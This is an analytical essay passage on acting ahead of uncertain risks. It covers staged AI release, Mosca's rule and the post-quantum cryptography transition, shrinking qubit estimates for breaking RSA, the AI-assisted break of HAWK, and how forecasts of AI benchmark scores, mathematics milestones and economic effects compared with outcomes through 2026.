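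The drug differs from this calculation in that the danger grows with the dose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doctor plans ten increasing doses. She thinks there is a 50% chance that none of them is lethal, and that otherwise the lethal threshold is equally likely to be at any of the ten. The first dose then carries a 5% risk. After nine safe doses, the tenth carries a 9% risk, which is also all the danger still ahead, down from 50% at the start. So the patient is right that the drug now looks safer overall, even though the next dose is riskier than the first, as the doctor says.

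Alexander recognizes that his argument could be used to excuse any alarmist. He imagines Penny Panic, who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so her repeated failures should count against her. The two cases here differ in whether the danger rises over time. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently, which is a reason to expect more danger from each new model. Routine recombinant DNA experiments were all about equally risky. If each had carried even a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a noticeable outbreak, a million of them would have caused about ten. The uneventful years after 1975 were therefore strong evidence that the fear was misplaced, but the uneventful months of 2019 were weak evidence about later language models.

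Alexander's argument defends the doctor's reputation, but it doesn't help her patient decide at which dose to stop. She would need to test his blood between doses, and a staged release is meant to provide the same kind of check. It works only if mild harm appears before severe harm, and early enough for someone to notice before the next release. OpenAI left about three months between versions of GPT-2, but it did not report the influence campaigns it had feared until five years later.

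## Quantum computers and encryption: acting decades ahead of an unknown date

People who protect secrets from future quantum computers cannot count on an early warning like the mild misuse of GPT-2 that OpenAI could look for before it released the next version. A spy agency with a machine that could read other countries' encrypted messages would keep it secret, and might already have years of copied messages to read. Cryptographers, who design and attack codes, therefore began to prepare long before anyone could say when such a machine would exist.

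### What a quantum computer would break

Two computers that connect over the internet usually start with *public-key cryptography*, which lets them agree on a secret key even if others are listening. RSA, one of the main methods, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. The product commonly has 2,048 binary digits (617 decimal digits), and no ordinary computer could factor it in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method, relies on a different operation that is also hard to reverse. Both methods also provide digital signatures, which show that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender.

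Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and they can do a few kinds of calculation far faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that factoring is one of them. His method finds the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders when successive powers of 2 are divided by 15. These run 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 1 again, repeating every four steps. Halving four gives the exponent 2, and the factors are 2<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 3 and 2<sup>2</sup> + 1 = 5. For a number of 2,048 binary digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow, but a large enough quantum computer could find its length. A related method breaks cryptography based on elliptic curves.

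Once two computers share a key, they switch to a different kind of cipher, such as AES, which is much safer from quantum attack. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), a quantum attack on the 128-bit version of AES would have to run the cipher about 2<sup>64</sup> times in sequence. At a billion runs a second, that would take nearly 600 years. Replacing the public-key methods is therefore the urgent task.

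Protecting encrypted messages from quantum computers is urgent because spies can copy the messages now and read them once they have such a computer. President Donald Trump gave this as a reason for the executive order on encryption he signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this problem into a simple rule, which Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, used to argue for an early switch. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to switch to safe encryption, and *z* the number of years until the machine exists. An organisation should act now if

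*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years, needs eight years to replace its encryption, and expects a quantum computer that can break its current encryption to exist in fifteen years. If the hospital starts today, it will still send records under the old encryption until year 8, and the last of them must stay secret until year 18. Anyone who has copied the records can read them from year 15, so those sent between years 5 and 8 will be exposed too early. To avoid this, the hospital would have had to start three years ago, and each further year of delay exposes another year of records.

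The hospital reached this conclusion by accepting the fifteen-year forecast, without assuming that forecasts tend to be too late or have ever been wrong. The other two numbers come from its own affairs, so it can estimate them much better than the date of a future invention.

A past surprise matters here only if it changes *z*. If the hospital thinks forecasts usually run five years late, it should set *z* at 10 and will have eight years of exposed records instead of three. If it thinks quantum engineers promise too much, it might set *z* at 30 and could then safely wait twelve years. For digital signatures, *x* is often close to zero, because a forger needs the machine while people still trust the old signatures. With the original *y* and *z*, the hospital could wait seven years before replacing its signatures.

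In 2015, Mosca also estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA with 2,048-bit numbers by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. A hospital that started its eight-year switch to new encryption in 2015 could keep all its records safe only if no such computer existed before 2033, so on his odds it would probably have exposed some records. No such computer had appeared by late 2026, but this is hardly evidence against his estimates, because he had given that outcome a six in seven chance.

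The rule doesn't account for the cost of switching or whether anyone wants the records, so it can show that an organisation is late but not that hurrying is worth the money.

### From a competition to a deadline

Governments responded slowly to Shor's result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened an international competition for *post-quantum* encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones, in 2016, 22 years after the result. It published the first three standards in August 2024. Most organisations could not begin a large-scale switch before then, so in 2016 *y* was much longer than the eight years in the example.

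Trump's order requires US agencies to switch their most important systems, apart from national security systems, to post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Putting keys first makes sense under Mosca's rule, because attackers are already copying encrypted messages to decrypt later.

NIST's final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), set dates for other uses in October 2026. The agency will discourage RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and forbid them under its standards after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). If an organisation uses them until 2035 to send data that must stay secret for ten years, that data is safe only if no quantum computer can break the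 encryption before 2045.

Other governments have chosen similar dates. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists 2030 for Australia and 2031 and 2035 for Canada. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish moving to post-quantum encryption by 2029. NIST warned that the federal deadlines "leave little margin". In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035.

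### The machine shrinks on paper

Mosca's *z* depends partly on how large a machine the job needs, and researchers have repeatedly cut that estimate through theoretical work alone. Qubits are unreliable, so engineers group many *physical qubits* into one *logical qubit* to correct errors. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break 2048-bit RSA in eight hours. Measured as qubits multiplied by time, this was about a hundredth of comparable earlier estimates. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut the number to under a million, running for less than a week.

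Gidney's 2025 design needs fewer qubits mainly because it uses more compact arithmetic, stores idle logical qubits more densely and uses less space to prepare the special states that the calculation consumes. It also runs for much longer, so the total qubit-hours fell by less than the number of qubits did. The earlier design used twenty million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's unrounded figures, about 900,000 qubits for five days, come to about 107 million, which is only a third less. But engineers struggle to supply enough qubits, so a smaller machine still brings the danger closer, even if it is slower.

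Part of the saving came from overturning what Gidney recalls as a common belief, that a quantum computer needed at least *n* logical qubits to factor a number with *n* binary digits because the arithmetic seemed to require that much space. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed how to do it with little more than half that number. Their method was extremely slow, and Gidney cut the computation it needed by a factor of more than a hundred. The 2024 result probably surprised many specialists, but it is hard to count as a surprise in the strict sense because the belief was informal and nobody seems to have assigned it a probability.

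Newer designs have gone lower still.

| Published | Physical qubits to break 2,048-bit RSA | Machine assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | Superconducting chip, each qubit linked to its neighbours |
| 2025 | under 1 million | The same |
| Early 2026 | under 100,000 | Superconducting, with each qubit linked to ten others |
| March 2026 | about 67,000 to 102,000, depending on speed | Movable single atoms |
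| October 2026 | 22,593 | Superconducting "cat" qubits, which rarely make one of the two usual kinds of error |

Gidney said he saw no way to save another factor of ten on the same assumptions. The 2026 figures do not contradict him, because they assume different hardware. Pinnacle, the design in the third row, would run for nearly a month. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, notes that researchers have not yet simulated Pinnacle's error correction thoroughly. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the atom figures, and the 10,000 in its title is a lower limit for a smaller task than breaking RSA. The last figure, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), roughly doubles to 45,000 if one of its assumptions changes.

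The estimated number of qubits needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography has fallen more steeply. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a review of the threat to cryptocurrencies, cites a 2022 estimate of 317 million physical qubits to break a standard curve within an hour. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated that under half a million could do it in minutes. Without revealing their design, they published a mathematical proof that it worked as they described. Other researchers openly published a comparable design in June, so the secrecy delayed public access to such a design by about three months.

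A lower estimate of the qubits needed shortens *z* by an amount that depends on how fast the hardware improves. If the number of usable qubits doubles every two years, cutting the number required by a factor of about 22 brings the date forward by about nine years. If usable qubits double every four years, the same cut brings it forward by about eighteen.

### Hardware promised and hardware delivered

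Builders of quantum computers have often missed their own target dates. In 2007 the Canadian company D-Wave forecast a machine with about 1,000 qubits by the end of 2008. It delivered one in 2015, and that type of machine cannot run Shor's algorithm. In August 2018 the American company Rigetti said it would build a 128-qubit computer within a year, but its newest model at the end of 2024 had 84 qubits. IBM, however, said in 2020 that it would build a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023, and it did.

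That chip was still one of the largest in mid-2026. *Quantum Horizon* puts the best hardware at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. It also notes that even the researchers with the most alarming estimates agree that no code-breaking machine exists. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 800 times as many physical qubits as IBM's chip has. The atom design needs far fewer, but having enough atoms does not mean engineers can control them accurately enough for days.

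The falling estimates support a shorter *z*, while the records of D-Wave and Rigetti support a longer one. Coker reports Microsoft's warning that a code-breaking machine could arrive within five years, but Microsoft sells quantum technology and has a commercial interest in making such a machine seem close.

Gidney backed the plan to discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, although he did not expect a large enough machine by 2030 and did not try to settle when one would arrive. He wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". He also quoted a saying among cryptographers that attacks always get better. This is a modest use of the past, since the saying concerns the direction of progress in one well-documented field and he did not derive a date from it.

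### Replacements that failed

Switching early carries its own risk, because new methods have had less testing than old ones. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on a laptop, and another researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. An organisation that had replaced RSA with SIKE alone would have become less safe, because a laptop could break SIKE, while nobody had a quantum computer large enough to break RSA.

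The latest failure is HAWK. NIST asked for more signature methods in 2022, and in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it advanced HAWK and eight other candidates (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). According to a participant in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on the competition's mailing list, NIST had already named HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge.

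On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack reduced the number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> to about 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought, and longer keys would remove most of its appeal.

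HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack appeared, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), although Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that "we went one step too far" in making HAWK efficient. Three or four earlier attacks had come close, and a person reached similar results later that week. The model therefore seems to have finished work that people had nearly completed, which is still impressive after two years of expert review.

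### Why the failures cost so little

Nobody was relying on HAWK. NIST had not approved it, and the attack did not affect NIST's 2024 standards, which already covered signatures. The competition is meant to find such flaws, and Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, had encouraged outsiders to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

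NIST had also avoided depending on one mathematical approach. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) compares the nine candidates to insurance, because they come from four mathematical families. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new method has a 20% chance of a hidden fatal flaw. An agency that backs one method has a 20% chance of ending up with no secure method. If it backs three whose flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. One discovery could break three methods from the same family, so variety matters as much as number.

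Starting early also gave researchers time to find flaws. SIKE's designers submitted it in 2017, and it survived almost five years of study before researchers found its flaw. If governments had waited for clear signs of a code-breaking machine and then run a two-year competition, they could have adopted SIKE without knowing about the flaw. AI models may now find such flaws faster, but Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to check another of the model's results, an attack on a weakened form of AES.

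Organisations can also limit the damage from a bad choice by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker must break both. Google and Cloudflare did this in 2019 when they tested SIKE on real web traffic. NIST's new guidance allows the combination for particularly sensitive systems, although running both methods takes more computing.

AI Impacts included this field in its survey of people who acted decades ahead. It gave Open Quantum Safe, a project that develops post-quantum software, 6.80 out of 10, close to Szilard's 7.24, though only after about half an hour's research. The survey was looking for people who had to prepare with little feedback. Cryptographers had an unusual advantage because they could look for flaws in each other's work, even though they could not test it against the future quantum computers they were preparing for. Most of the flaws they found could be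 exploited without a quantum computer.

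## Forecasts of AI progress against what happened, 2016 to 2026

Many recorded forecasts about AI come due within a year or two, so it is possible to check whether their errors run in one direction. Since 2021 AI systems have usually scored higher on tests than forecasters expected. Predictions that AI would take over whole occupations have usually named too early a date. The evidence about test scores is much better than the evidence about occupations. AI companies' revenue does not fit this pattern, because it has grown faster than even enthusiasts forecast.

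### Paying people to predict test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. The most notable were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 on each question. They predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores.

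Forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH in June 2022 would be 12.7%, when the record was 6.9%. The best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their forecasts (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The forecasters came closer on the other two tests. AI did somewhat better than they predicted at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat worse at recognising pictures altered to fool it.

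Hypermind's software limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks most AI researchers would have done worse. In 2021 he was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

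The MATH result also depended partly on timing. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had fallen a day earlier. The forecasters still failed to anticipate a large jump, but when progress comes in jumps, the size and even the direction of an error can depend on the exact date in the question.

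### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it asked 169 people questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

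| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four happening would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about one in 32,000. But better language models raised all the scores, so the results were likely to happen together. If they always did, the probability could be as high as 2.3%, or one in 43. The tournament is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI in those three years, but the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

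The participants expected much faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they had not simply underestimated new technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Those who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about long-term catastrophe as those who did badly, so the results did not show whose fears to trust.

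### Two Millennium problems in three months

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to another, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of liquids and gases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

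Several groups had recorded dates or odds. In November 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed its users' estimates for isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports a later Metaculus estimate and one by the mathematician Terence Tao. Traders on a prediction market had bet on *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, whose list includes the Riemann hypothesis. *Wave 2* (2025) gives the views of 277 experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025.

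| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Next Millennium problem solved | September 2031 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis solved | December 2059 | November 2026 |
| Tao, October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2050 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, days before the proof | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2035 | November 2026 |
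| Prediction market, December 2025 | AI solves a listed conjecture before 2027 | 13% | Yes |
| LEAP experts, August to September 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | Solved, but see below |

The Metaculus dates overstate the surprise a little. By November 2025, only 21 people had forecast the date for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many users do not keep their forecasts current. He thinks that just before the proof, people expected it somewhat earlier than 2035 but much later than 2026.

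The LEAP figure for 2027 is not clearly a forecasting error either, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 2% for 2027 for this reason. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the experts' figure, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

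A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. In early 2025 Hassabis said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and press reports later suggested that he meant Navier-Stokes. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about these problems. A different company solved Navier-Stokes about twenty months after Hassabis spoke. Hassabis had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, but he also knew what his researchers were working on. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the best-informed team sees a breakthrough coming when most experts do not.

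Low forecasts were sometimes right. On Metaculus, 73 people answered clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which set a deadline of July 2025. Their median forecast was 1%, and no AI system solved one in time, but this forecast is rarely mentioned.

One reply to the 2026 results is that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than people thought. Yudkowsky's own essay had raised the same problem, that machines first achieve the feats whose difficulty people most overestimated. This applies with some force to the 722 manuscripts, each on an open problem, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, since the company could publish whatever its model had solved. It applies less to the Millennium problems, because the Clay Institute fixed that list in 2000 and people had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as a sign of very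 advanced AI. According to Häggström, Nate Soares accepted that the hypothesis might have been easier than expected, and added that finding far more efficient methods for AI might also be easier than expected.

### Dates that keep moving

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but the forecasts have been unstable. In several surveys, Katja Grace and her collaborators have asked AI researchers the same questions, including when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do so for every occupation. The years below, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, are those by which the researchers collectively gave each outcome a 50% chance.

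| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every occupation moved 28 years later. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in the later surveys put 15 further off than before. In 2022, these revisions suggested that AI researchers tended to expect too much. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, researchers gave much earlier dates.

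The wording of the questions affects forecasts as much as new developments in AI do. An occupation is made of tasks, so the dates in the two columns should nearly agree, but they are 69 to 104 years apart. Grace and colleagues also asked about tasks in two ways. Some researchers named the year by which they gave a 50% chance, and others gave the chance for a stated year. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast for tasks moved between 2022 and 2023.

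Yudkowsky and Soares report in *If Anyone Builds It* that the Metaculus estimate for general AI moved twelve years earlier between 2021 and 2022, and another four years earlier the next year. Forecasters who expect to name an earlier date next year should name it now. If anything, their median should move later with each year that passes without general AI, because the earliest possible dates drop out. Two large moves to earlier dates in a row therefore suggest that the 2021 forecasters gave too little weight to fast progress, though forecasters may also have overreacted to ChatGPT.

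Current estimates still depend heavily on who is asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for human-level AI among respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey, most of whom were recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. In spring 2026 the LEAP experts' median for AGI was 2050, but they were answering a different question, in which AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour.

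### Machines that should have arrived already

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the late 1950s, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. AI has therefore not always beaten forecasts, even on a clear test such as chess.

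In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI programs for use in radiology, and hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton said that year that he had meant only the reading of images and had been wrong about the timing. Also in 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that self-driving cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024.

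None of these men gave a probability, and people remember their predictions largely because they were wrong. The predictions show that prominent experts sometimes expect too much of AI, but not how often.

A trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides a better record because its researchers collected forecasts beforehand. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Economists expected 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI. Even after the trial, the programmers believed the tools had saved them time.

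The finding concerned a small group using early 2025 tools on projects where they were already fast, and METR has since had trouble repeating it. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). If the developers who gain most from the tools stay away, the measured speed-up will be too small. METR now thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). The economists and machine-learning experts of 2025 may therefore have expected too large a speed-up too early.

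### Scores, sales and jobs

The best comparison of test scores with wider effects comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Many of its questions cover the same concerns as *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development and far surpasses humans within a few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

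| Measure | When forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
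| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecaster was close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. The actual gain was 1.7 times the predicted gain on Cybench, 1.4 times on OSWorld, 0.8 times on SWE-Bench and almost exactly as predicted on the other two. These errors were much smaller than those in 2022.

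In proportion, respondents erred most on public concern about technology, which they put about three times too high, though many of them probably just picked a small round number. Epoch AI found the miss on revenue more striking. The survey's starting figure was months out of date, but that doesn't fully explain the miss. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Respondents underestimated revenue even though they were unusually inclined to expect rapid progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

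The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A single event forecast at 30% is not very surprising, but some who explained their forecasts had doubted that AI could give non-experts useful help with such weapons, and this proved wrong.

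Researchers disagree about what the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its practical effects means. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not risk learning quickly on real roads. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads, and that people have adopted chatbots without waiting for their employers. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It also notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

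Much of this dispute is about how to measure use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which suggests very fast adoption, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Revenue is evidence that customers think AI is worth paying for, but as the METR trial showed, people can be pleased with a tool that slows them down.

AI systems surpassed human experts on RE-Bench in 2025, but strong scores on research tests did not mean that AI could do research unaided. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and few things going on at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

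The evidence that AI has beaten forecasts on tests is fairly strong for 2021 to 2024 and for mathematics in 2026, but weak for the 2025 scores. The evidence that economic use has lagged behind forecasts is weaker, since it rests on a few famous predictions and one trial, and the revenue figures contradict it. Of the predictions here that work will be fully automated, only Simon's has passed its deadline, so saying that the others will miss theirs would be another forecast.

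### Whether forecasters have learned

A year after the MATH surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later checked in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did, and both had corrected by about the right amount for the earlier surprise.

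Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods already published at the time would have given 74.2%. One participant in both Hypermind and the 2022 tournament commented that he had skipped the MMLU questions because he already knew GPT-4's unpublished score. Outside forecasters may be predicting results that people inside the companies have already seen, which would help explain why their forecasts keep being too low.

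The LEAP panel began after these events and still set its early forecasts too low, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the panel's first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In November and December 2025, its experts predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than the percentages suggest because, as a commenter pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast for 2026 implied about two.

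In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's *time horizon*, here the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had made more than four-fifths of the predicted gain in under three weeks. The same experts had raised their estimates of AI's overall importance since 2025, but only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, which was too small a correction.

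The panel's forecasts of economic use cannot be checked until later. The median expert forecasts were that AI would assist 18% of American working hours in 2030 and that self-driving cars would provide 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in 2027, about 27 times the share in late 2024. Mayland assumed that the self-driving share would double every year, which gave 2.2% for 2027. If his figure proves closer, the experts will have overestimated the spread of self-driving cars despite underestimating AI test scores.

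Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task an 80% chance and a harder one 20%. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had achieved two of the easier tasks by finishing two Pokémon games and earning a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it had also effectively achieved a harder one, a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, though doubts remained about how well AI could write it up. It had come nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she was not sure it had managed a child's birthday party. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

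Cotra had also estimated how soon AI might take over AI research. Although the earlier milestones had come sooner than she had forecast, she wrote that she did not think she should "mechanically increase" those estimates. She had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so an error on them need not carry over to a larger, vaguer question.

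A second reason to be careful about shortening a forecast is that the forecaster may have already corrected for past errors. Suppose a forecaster used to predict ten years for things that took five. She notices this and now halves her first guess. Her first guess for the next capability is sixteen years, so she predicts eight. A reader who remembers only her old record halves that again and gets four. If a protective measure takes six years to put in place, he will wrongly conclude that it can't be finished in time.

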